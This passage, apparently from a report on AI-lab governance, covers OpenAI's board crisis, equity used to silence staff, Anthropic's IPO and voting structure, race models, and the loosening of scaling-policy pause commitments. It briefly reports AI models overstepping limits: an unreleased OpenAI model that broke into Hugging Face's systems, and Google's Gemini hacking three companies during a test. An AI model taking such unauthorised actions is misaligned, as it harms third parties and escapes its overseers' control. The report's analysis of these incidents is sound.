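Talks to bring Altman back failed over the weekend. The board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, whose share price had fallen on the news, then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group.

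On Monday the staff published a letter to the board, which more than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. They said they might join Microsoft's new group unless all the directors resigned and the company reinstated Altman and Brockman. They also said Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised to match their pay. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed.

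The letter also alleged that the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The remark shocked many people, but it fits the duties of a charity's board. If the directors thought OpenAI was doing more harm than good, the charity's purpose could have required them to let it collapse. But Microsoft was ready to hire everyone, so a collapse probably wouldn't have stopped the work. The same people would have continued much of it at a company with no such board.

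Late on Tuesday the board agreed to bring Altman back. Sutskever and two of the outside directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board. The third outside director, Adam D'Angelo, stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. The share sale closed in February 2024 at the $80 billion valuation, and Altman regained his board seat in March.

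### Money, loyalty and a badly explained decision

The employees had a strong financial reason to want Altman back, but many also admired him and credited him with the company's success. Most had friends at OpenAI and liked their work, so even an employee without equity might have signed the letter calling for his return to keep the company together.

The directors also gave employees little reason to support them. Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm's review, completed in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or OpenAI's finances. Toner later said the directors had acted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. But as far as employees could tell that weekend, the board was asking them to give up their shares and perhaps their jobs over complaints about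 Altman's honesty that it would not describe. Even someone willing to sacrifice a great deal for safety could have refused that request.

Some safety researchers sided with the staff. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI smarter than people, publicly called for the board to resign. Six months later he left the company, saying that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". It therefore seems unlikely that he had backed Altman's return because he cared more about profit than safety.

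The number of signatures is also weaker evidence of individual employees' views than it seems. Once most of the staff had signed, one more name made almost no difference to the outcome, while refusing might have damaged an employee's standing with Altman if he came back. Business Insider reported that December that some staff had felt pressure to sign and that few wanted to work for Microsoft. The shareholders in Hart and Zingales's example face a similar problem.

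The best evidence for the role of equity would be a comparison of employees with large and small stakes, but nobody has published one. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* says it "can only speculate" about why the board lost. The pending sale probably made employees angrier and quicker to act, but the revolt might have happened without it.

The episode is stronger evidence about power, because OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. A board with a clear safety reason and evidence for it might have kept enough of the staff on its side. But it would have had to persuade people who stood to lose millions of dollars by agreeing, and that becomes harder as the shares rise in value.

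### Using vested shares to keep people quiet

Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI required departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose all of their vested equity, even though vested shares are supposed to belong to the employee.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign the exit agreement when he left that spring. He expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. People who signed kept their shares but could not warn the public about what they had seen or explain their silence.

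Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that contained such provisions and his signature. He may have signed them without noticing the provisions. The threat could work without being carried out, because OpenAI had no reason to take equity from people who kept quiet.

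OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from the ban on criticism unless the company had made a matching promise not to criticise them. Its rules also let it put pressure on former employees by excluding them from tender offers, since shares that their owners cannot sell are worth much less. After CNBC reported on those rules in June 2024, OpenAI said it would treat current and former staff alike.

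Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, though unlike OpenAI's, they did not put vested equity at risk. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged in July 2024 that using these clauses conflicted with the company's mission, and said that anyone who had signed one was free to raise safety concerns.

The OpenAI terms are firmer evidence of a link between equity and safety than the staff revolt, because they don't require guessing at anyone's motives. Employees who spoke out risked losing equity, and they had more to lose as the company's valuation rose. A researcher with $100,000 of shares at a small lab might give them up to speak freely. The same percentage of a company a hundred times as valuable would be worth $10 million. But public exposure ended the practice within weeks, which suggests that a prominent lab finds such terms hard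 to defend once people know about them.

### Anthropic's founders, employees and trust

Anthropic's success has made its founders very rich. Each of the seven held between 241 million and 245 million shares at the end of September 2026, including some options and unvested stock, according to Financial Express. At the offering price, each holding was worth a little over $20 billion. The Los Angeles Times reported that Forbes put Dario Amodei's net worth at just over $14 billion before the listing and $22.7 billion by the afternoon of the first day of trading.

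Early employees made fortunes as well. Someone with $10 million of shares at the time of the 2025 tender offer could have sold $2 million worth and kept the rest. After its first day of trading, Anthropic's valuation was about 28 times what it had been at the tender offer. Even if new shares had cut everyone's percentage by a quarter, the remaining $8 million of stock would have been worth about $170 million.

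Employees other than the founders also receive Class E shares, which have no claim on profits and carry votes only on certain limited matters. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, describes these as votes on "specified protections". As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, employees and founders together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's filing also provides for the possibility that the trust's special share will cease to exist, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

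If Mowshowitz is right, employees have a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff exercised by threatening to resign. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei over a safety dispute, the founders and staff could vote to override the trust. The outcome would affect the value of every voter's own shares.

But the founders would need the employees' agreement, so the employees could also protect the trust. If they believed that the trust's directors had a good reason for dismissing Amodei, they could refuse to join the founders, and the dismissal would stand. How well this protects the trust depends on the majority required and on who works at Anthropic at the time of the vote. The company had only about 800 employees in early 2025, and many of them had joined when it was a risky bet and its concern for safety was a large part of its appeal. People who join a company worth more than a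 trillion dollars may care just as much about safety, but people who don't care about it also have more reason to join.

### What a pledge to donate changes

The founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity is voluntary, according to the Los Angeles Times, so nobody can force them to keep it. Employees can pledge shares too, and Anthropic matches their gifts with shares of its own. Lichtenberg calculates that each founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote, so the donations won't weaken the founders' control.

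A founder who keeps the pledge has much less to gain personally from a high share price. If a safety decision lowers the value of a $20 billion holding by 10 percent, the founder loses $400 million and charities lose $1.6 billion.

The founder may still care about the $1.6 billion. Let d be the fraction of the shares pledged, and v the value the founder places on a dollar for charity compared with a dollar to keep. The founder's interest in the share price, as a fraction of what it would be with no pledge, is then

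(1 − d) + d × v

If a founder has pledged 80 percent to charity and places no value on the donation, the share price matters to them a fifth as much as it did before the pledge. If they value a charitable dollar half as much as a personal one, it matters 60 percent as much, and if they value the two equally, it matters as much as before. A founder who already has billions of dollars may well value a charitable dollar more than a personal one, because more personal money wouldn't change their life while a donation might save someone else's, and in that case the pledge makes the share price matter more to them.

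The pledge also makes it easier to justify a decision that protects the share price. A founder who would recognize weakening a safeguard for personal gain as selfish can see it, perhaps sincerely, as doing good if a foundation will use the money to fund vaccines or safety research. Matching strengthens this motive because Anthropic adds its own shares to the charity's stake for every share pledged.

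Charities that expect some of this money may also have an interest in the company's success. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, according to Lichtenberg. They were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. An organisation hoping for a grant from that fund, or from the founders, could become reluctant to criticise the company whose stock would fund the grant.

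Selling the shares would solve most of this, because once a charity has moved the money into other investments, neither it nor the donor needs Anthropic's share price to stay high. Funders worried about drift should therefore consider how soon the founders give their shares away and how soon the charities sell them, as well as the percentage pledged.

### Employees who pushed for more caution

Equity doesn't reliably make employees put profit first. Some people with valuable shares have resigned over safety or called for slower development. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, and Daniel Kokotajlo was willing to lose most of his family's money when he left the company.

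Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, shortly before the listing, and wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to the Los Angeles Times, his message started discussions across the industry about the speed of AI development, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown. One employee therefore drew a public response from the chief executive without a vote or a threat to the company's operations.

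Resigning is costly, so it is good evidence that the people who do it are sincere, but it reveals little about the people who stay. Resignations can also make drift more likely, because each one removes somebody who might have objected to the next decision. If the most safety-minded tenth of a lab's staff left every year and newcomers with average views replaced them, the lab would become less cautious even if nobody changed their mind.

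In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. That is more people than signed OpenAI's staff letter, and it shows that concern about the speed of development extends well beyond the few who resign.

These employees gave up much less by signing than they would have by resigning. They kept their jobs and shares, and they asked for measures that would apply to competing labs as well as their own. A slowdown at one lab could send its customers to rivals and lower the value of its employees' stock, while a slowdown at every lab might leave its competitive position unchanged. An employee with a lot of equity can therefore consistently support a slowdown across the industry and oppose one at their own lab alone. A better test of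 equity's effect would be whether the staff of one lab demanded a costly delay that its rivals did not have to match.

### Paying staff in other ways

A lab could tie part of its equity pay to safety. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests performance share units, whose payout after about three years depends on whether the company has met set goals. Staff would receive more shares if the lab avoided accidents and fewer if it did not. But somebody has to define an accident and measure the results. The chapter cites research finding that executives nearly always meet the social and environmental targets in their pay plans, and it favors an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust over a board that might itself drift. Three years is also too short for dangers that take a decade to appear, and few people would accept a job that withheld much of their pay for a decade.

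The chapter also describes unusual kinds of debt that would let a lab pay its staff in cash. One is a bond the lab doesn't have to repay if it meets its social goals. Another is a cheap loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute everyone else's stake and give staff a reason to oppose drift. Both depend on investors willing to accept low returns for the sake of the mission, and according to the chapter, there are probably too few of them to finance a frontier lab.

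Success has given Anthropic the reserves to pay employees more in cash and less in stock. But many would probably refuse that exchange while they expected the shares to keep rising, and a rival offering equity might hire them away. A lab can more easily set fair terms for departing employees before its shares are worth much. A funder could ask it to promise from the start that employees will never have to stay silent to keep their vested shares, and that those who resign can sell on the same terms as those who stay.

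## How competition raises the price of keeping a commitment

A lab that slows down alone can lose customers to its rivals, so the cost of a safeguard depends partly on what those rivals do while the lab puts it in place.

### A race between two labs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

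A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e, called enmity in the model, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two labs know each other's capabilities. The leader's capability is 1.0, the follower's is 0.9, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can win with any level below 0.4. Winning that way is worth almost 0.4 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. So the follower cuts its precautions, and the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead.

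The cutting stops when the leader's safety has fallen to 0.2. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.1, and its payoff would then be less than the 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 it gets by losing. The leader then wins the race, with an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster.

In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With e still at 0.5, a larger lead changes the outcome completely:

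| Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 80 percent |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 40 percent |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | None |

In this model, the pressure comes from close rivals rather than from success itself. If a third lab with a capability of 0.3 joined the close race in the first row, it couldn't win even with no precautions, because the leader's score is 0.8. It would therefore lose nothing by being careful. It would come under pressure only if it caught up with the others, and the pressure would go away if it then pulled far ahead. Technical success therefore raises the risk of drift when it brings a lab level with several leading rivals, but may lower the risk when it puts the lab far ahead of them.

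Enmity matters as much as the size of the lead. With a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.5 if enmity is 0.2, but only 0.1 if enmity is 1. A safety-motivated lab whose founders think the leader is reckless has a strong reason to stop it from winning, so it will accept more risk to overtake it, and the leader will cut its precautions in response.

Extra competitors usually raise the risk of disaster too, because they tend to narrow the gap between the best two. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 67 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 83 percent with five. Knowing the teams' capabilities can also add to the danger. With two teams, the chance would fall to 50 percent if neither knew anyone's capability, including its own. Labs can test each other's released models, so they are closer to the informed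 case.

Changing one assumption can reverse the gloomy result. The model treats every precaution as a handicap, but some customers prefer a safer product. Let k be the share of a precaution's cost that the lab gets back in this way, so that its score is c − (1 − k) × s. The leader's safety then becomes

s = lead / (e × (1 − k)), up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.1 and e at 0.5, safety is 0.2 if the lab recovers none of the cost of safety, 0.4 if it recovers half, and 1 if it recovers four fifths. Competition therefore threatens safeguards that customers will pay for, such as protection of their own data, much less than it threatens safeguards that mainly protect people other than the customers.

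The model also assumes a single race. A real lab that loses one round can release another AI model a few months later, which should make it less desperate to win. But this won't reassure a lab's managers if they believe that AI will soon build its own successors and make an early lead permanent.

### Why the pressure begins at the frontier

A lab's pause can slow the frontier only when the lab is close to it, which is also when the lab has much to lose by pausing. Suppose a lab leads by two months and pauses for three. It ends up a month behind, and customers who want the best model start to leave, along with researchers who want to work on it. Governments may also pay less attention to its advice. A lab that is already twelve months behind can pause for three months without losing much, because nobody was relying on it for the best model, but its pause doesn't slow the frontier.

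A lab that delays to keep a commitment loses revenue during the delay and can also fall behind a rival. The second loss may last longer, because the rival may stay ahead.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) examines governance documents, public statements and reports for signs of this pressure at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong concludes that competition can reduce the influence of ethical oversight on a company's decisions while leaving it formally in place, for example by giving reviewers too little time or no authority to stop a release. But all four companies face intense competition, so without a comparison group under less pressure, the study can't show that competition was the cause.

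Semafor reported that early in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. OpenAI did slow down that August, at least briefly. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests indicated that another, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both as background to the decision.

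Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns by trial and error, and kept its largest planned run on hold. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), Altman said the whole industry should coordinate on shared safety standards but that OpenAI was acting on its own for now. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* called the pause one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model over security.

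The pause shows that a lab can slow down unilaterally despite close competition. It is weaker evidence that a lab would accept a long slowdown, because two weeks is short and OpenAI had legal and commercial reasons to be careful, as well as safety reasons, after breaking into another company's systems.

The monitoring that OpenAI added is a more lasting burden. It takes about 20 percent extra computing power, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If a lab with a fixed supply of computers monitored all its work this way, it could do about a sixth less than a rival that had the same computers and skipped the monitoring.

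### Anthropic makes its promise to pause depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was built on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before going further. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time.

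In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security against theft, it would "pause training" until that security was in place. A footnote allowed an exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own because the extra risk it added would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

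Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says of its industry-wide recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The remaining promises to delay, in an appendix on competitors, cover only "highly capable" models. The working test for such a model is whether it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

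| Situation | May 2025 policy | February 2026 policy, for highly capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Hold back until the required safeguards are in place | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Hold back, as above | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
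| A rival goes ahead without safeguards | May lower its own, with a public admission of the danger | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic can't tell what rivals are doing | Hold back, as above | Use its best judgment |

The first row closely matches the race model, since it commits Anthropic to caution only while its lead lasts. The last row is probably the most important change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to point to a careless rival before it could relax its safeguards. Now it has to wait only if it has clear evidence that no rival is close, or strong evidence that all close rivals are careful. Labs rarely have such evidence about each other's unreleased models, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that in many cases it won't know which situation it is in.

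The policy justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each developer's best choice depends on what the others do. According to the policy, if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan told TIME more bluntly, in a remark quoted by PC Gamer, that it hadn't made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

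Anthropic (2026) also gave three practical reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had only a weak case for asking others to act. The political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for more advanced models on its own. Protecting models from the most capable governments is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies, according to a report by the research organisation RAND that Anthropic cites.

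Anthropic also committed to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to admitting when it thinks a risk is high in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. Normally the chief executive and one other officer decide, but if rivals' conduct plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report. By July 2026, after four more revisions, the policy still had an appendix on competitors.

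### OpenAI's adjustment clause

Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had once said it would release nothing it rated above "medium risk". The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* instead allows the release of riskier models with suitable safeguards, and lets OpenAI relax those safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

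This clause is narrower than Anthropic's new policy because it takes effect only after a rival has acted, and uncertainty about rivals is not enough to trigger it. Its weakness is that it ties OpenAI's minimum standard to the least careful company. If safeguards were rated from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 80 and a careless rival at 20, the last condition would allow OpenAI to drop to 21. Only the condition on overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. If every other lab adopted the same clause, they could all drop to 21 because of a single company.

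OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 but still used the existing thresholds on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level and would need stronger safeguards.

### Drift, or a correction the mission required

On one reading, both companies gave up part of a safety commitment when it was about to become hard to keep. A promise to pause matters most when rivals don't pause, because that is when a lab will most want to break it. Anthropic's critics can also cite the company's statement that its October 2024 policy maintained its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". That sounds like a limit on what the company would do rather than a means to an end that it could give up.

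The other reading is that a safety-motivated lab should reduce the total danger from AI, and a pause that only changes which lab is ahead doesn't do that. An unconditional promise can also distort a lab's judgment. If calling a model dangerous would halt the company, its staff have a strong incentive to conclude that the model is safe. And a lab that openly rewrites a promise before it applies treats the public better than one that waits until the last moment and then breaks it.

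The test for drift is whether the founders would have accepted the general principle, and Anthropic's founders probably would have. They chose to build frontier models for the sake of safety research, so from the start they considered a place at the frontier worth some risk. The promise to pause came two years later, so it wasn't strictly a founding commitment.

But the principle doesn't justify everything Anthropic changed. The old footnote already covered the case where a rival goes ahead without safeguards, and the new policy says this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic mainly gained the freedom to continue when it doesn't know what its rivals are doing. The founders' known statements from 2021 don't settle who should get the benefit of the doubt in that case. Whether or not the change counts as drift, a funder who relied on the 2023 promise has lost some of the assurance it gave.

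OpenAI's clause is harder to reconcile with what the company said early on. In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), OpenAI expressed concern about a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. In the race model, this would remove a competitor and reduce enmity. The adjustment clause instead allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards so that it can keep competing, although it applies when a rival is careless, whereas the charter's promise was about a careful one. The clause permits drift, but OpenAI has not announced that it has used it.

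### "If we stop, someone worse leads"

Both policies rest on the idea that a careful lab's restraint would hand the lead to a careless one. Whether that is a good reason to continue depends on how likely it is and how much worse the other lab would be. Let r be the chance of a catastrophe if the lab continues. If it stops, then with probability q a rival takes over the lead and the chance becomes w. Otherwise the whole frontier slows down, and the chance falls to a lower figure, b. Continuing is safer when

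r < q × w + (1 − q) × b

If r is 10 percent, w is 15 percent and b is 2 percent, continuing is safer only if the chance of being replaced is above 62 percent. That threshold falls to 29 percent if the rival is much less careful, with w at 30 percent, and rises to 89 percent if the two labs are almost equally careful, with w at 11 percent. The argument is therefore sound when a much more reckless rival is close behind and would not slow down, but weak when the rivals are about as careful as the lab.

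Each time a lab uses the argument to justify dropping a safeguard, it also weakens the argument. Suppose the lab has dropped enough safeguards to raise its own risk from 10 to 14 percent, while the rival's stays at 15. Continuing is now safer only if the chance of being replaced is above 92 percent. A lab that used to be clearly better than its rivals may keep repeating the argument long after it has stopped being true.

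The conclusion is also often broader than the argument supports. At most, the argument shows that the lab should stay at the frontier. It justifies dropping a particular safeguard only if keeping it would make the lab lose its place there. OpenAI added its 20 percent of monitoring and stayed at the frontier, so a lab can keep some expensive safeguards without falling behind.

The argument was part of the case for founding OpenAI and Anthropic, but a lab far from the frontier can't use it to excuse a decision, because no rival would take the lead if it stopped. Once a lab succeeds, it can use the argument, but so can every other successful lab. The managers of three leading labs may each sincerely believe that their lab is more careful than the other two, but at most one of them can be right.

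The argument that a less careful company will go ahead anyway remains available to a lab because such a company will nearly always exist. A funder could make the argument harder to abuse by requiring a lab, each time it makes it, to name the rival, show how close the rival is and how much weaker its safeguards are, and explain why a shorter delay or a cheaper safeguard wouldn't do. Anthropic's risk reports have to cover part of this, by comparing its models and safeguards with those of competitors whenever it uses their conduct to justify going ahead.

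### Whether a leader can raise its rivals' standards

Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer, and there is some evidence that it did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, according to Anthropic, and some companies later added filters against help with biological weapons that resembled its own. GovAI counts eleven other companies with similar frameworks. California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these policies for rules that require leading developers to publish such frameworks. These rules may be the most important effect, because they also bind companies that would never have followed Anthropic's example.

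It is hard to know how much Anthropic influenced its rivals' decisions to publish safety policies. Governments were already pressing AI companies to publish them before an international summit in Britain in November 2023, so the rivals might have written theirs anyway. Anthropic also has an interest in claiming credit, though its account is more believable because it includes failures. Anthropic says its thresholds did not produce the agreement about risks it had hoped for, and that government action has been slow.

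Rivals have mostly copied the cheaper safety measures. A company can publish a framework without losing a sale, and a filter for questions about biological weapons affects few customers. Holding back a profitable model while others release theirs is expensive, and that practice has spread much less. OpenAI's framework allows an exception when rivals are careless, and Anthropic now promises to hold back on its own only when it has a clear lead. This pattern fits the version of the race model in which a lab recovers part of what a safeguard costs. A leading lab can get others to raise their standards where safety is cheap or where customers and regulators reward it.

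If rivals do follow a leader's example, they may also copy it when it weakens its commitments. A company that wants to weaken its own promises can now point out that Anthropic, with its reputation for caution, has done the same.

### Proposals for shared limits

A rule that applied to everyone would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of waiting. If a lab leads by two months and all labs have to wait for three, it still leads by two months afterwards. In the second half of 2026, the heads of the leading labs began to ask for such rules, as more than 1,100 AI company employees had done in July.

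Amodei set out the most detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed a law requiring frontier labs to assess their risks and admit outside testers. It would also place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block dangerous training. A lab would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

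On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed an agreement between labs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. It would limit how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limit in steps, each only after the labs had shown that their safeguards were adequate. The suggested measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied four days later, in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit that labs can game would bring back the original problem, because each lab would suspect the others of cheating.

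An agreement between labs may also run into antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. Felstead argues that fear of prosecution may deter labs from cooperating on safety, even when the fear is unfounded, and recommends legislation or official guidance to protect such agreements. A law like the one Amodei wants would mostly avoid this problem, but it needs political support. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it is supposed to restrain, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since a rule that delays every lab also protects the leading lab's position.

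The proposals are weak evidence that these labs have resisted drift, because a lab gives up little by asking for a rule until the rule passes. Its conduct in the meantime is stronger evidence. Anthropic's policy commits it, whatever its rivals do, to publishing its risk reports and to keeping its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons or replacing them with equally strong ones. Its goals for better security and monitoring are public targets and "not hard commitments".

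A lab could compromise between an open-ended pause and no promise at all by committing to a fixed wait before each major release, whatever its rivals were doing. The wait would be shorter than the lab's usual lead. Managers would know in advance how much time they were giving up, and would have less excuse for dropping the promise when a competitor came close.

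## How success can strengthen a lab's resistance

A lab with eager investors and plenty of cash can turn down money, customers and even governments, while a lab that nobody wants to fund has to take whatever terms it can get. Success can therefore make a commitment easier to keep, although it also means the lab gives up more by keeping it.

### When investors compete to get in

An investor will accept an unwelcome condition as long as the shares are still worth more than they cost. When Anthropic listed, it sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50. An investor who thought the shares were worth the opening price could have accepted conditions that cut their value by a quarter and still made a gain. By the end of the following week the shares had fallen to about $92, going by the prices in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and at that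 price a cut of a tenth would have eliminated the gain. A lab with one reluctant bidder, who offers no more than the shares are worth, has no room to impose such conditions.

Founders decide how to use this bargaining power. Anthropic's founders secured a majority of the ordinary votes and left the number of directors their trust elects unchanged. Bargaining power frees a lab to do what its founders want, so it protects the mission only while they believe in it. It also lasts only as long as investors are enthusiastic, so a lab that wants a protection to outlast that enthusiasm has to write it into the charter while it still has the power to do so.

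### What spare money buys

In research on organisations, slack means resources beyond what an organisation needs to keep running. One way to measure a lab's slack is to divide its reserves by the cost of keeping a commitment. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic's cash would cover about 16 delays of 90 days, leaving aside its computing commitments. A lab a thousandth of Anthropic's size with $20 million in the bank could afford two such delays.

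Companies with more money to spare tend to behave better. *The Corporate Social Performance–Financial Performance Link* (Waddock and Graves, 1997) compared the finances of 469 large American companies with ratings of how they treated employees, communities and the environment. Companies with better financial results later got higher ratings, but higher ratings were also followed by better financial results. Money might therefore lead to good conduct, good conduct might bring in money, or competent managers might produce both.

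Hong, Kubik and Scheinkman (2012) tried to separate these explanations in *Financial Constraints on Corporate Goodness*. The internet bubble of the late 1990s made capital cheap for many companies that had been short of it, and their social ratings rose temporarily relative to those of companies that had never been short of money. Because capital became cheap for reasons unrelated to the companies' conduct, this is better evidence that money itself makes a difference.

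Studies of physical safety support the same conclusion. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examined 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents, especially if they were small. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that worker injuries rose with a company's debts and fell when its cash flow improved.

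These findings mostly compare companies that are short of money with companies that are comfortable, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a comfortable company becomes enormously rich. Airlines also have a commercial reason to spend on safety whenever they can, because they lose passengers when their planes crash. An AI lab would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, and its most important commitments may cost far more, relative to its revenue, than a maintenance programme costs an airline.

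### Who is watching, and what they want

A prominent lab gets more attention from journalists and regulators and has a more valuable reputation to protect. In September 2026 Google disclosed that its Gemini AI had hacked into three companies during a test in May. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the disclosure followed an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. A reporter would have been less likely to question a little-known company. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that mishandling AI safety could damage its brand and its results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

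Scrutiny works best on what outsiders can see, such as a hacked company or a reworded policy. It works much less well on how carefully a lab tests a model it hasn't announced. The people watching also may not want the lab to keep its commitments. Customers and officials can punish a lab for being too strict, as happened to Anthropic in 2026.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for the department were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed uses such as offensive hacking. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the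 Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition.

That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, it said that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons and that such surveillance violated fundamental rights. Only the objection to weapons could lapse as models improve.

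On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude, called the company's concerns understandable, and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that Anthropic says the government had never publicly applied to an American company. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or an essential supplier.

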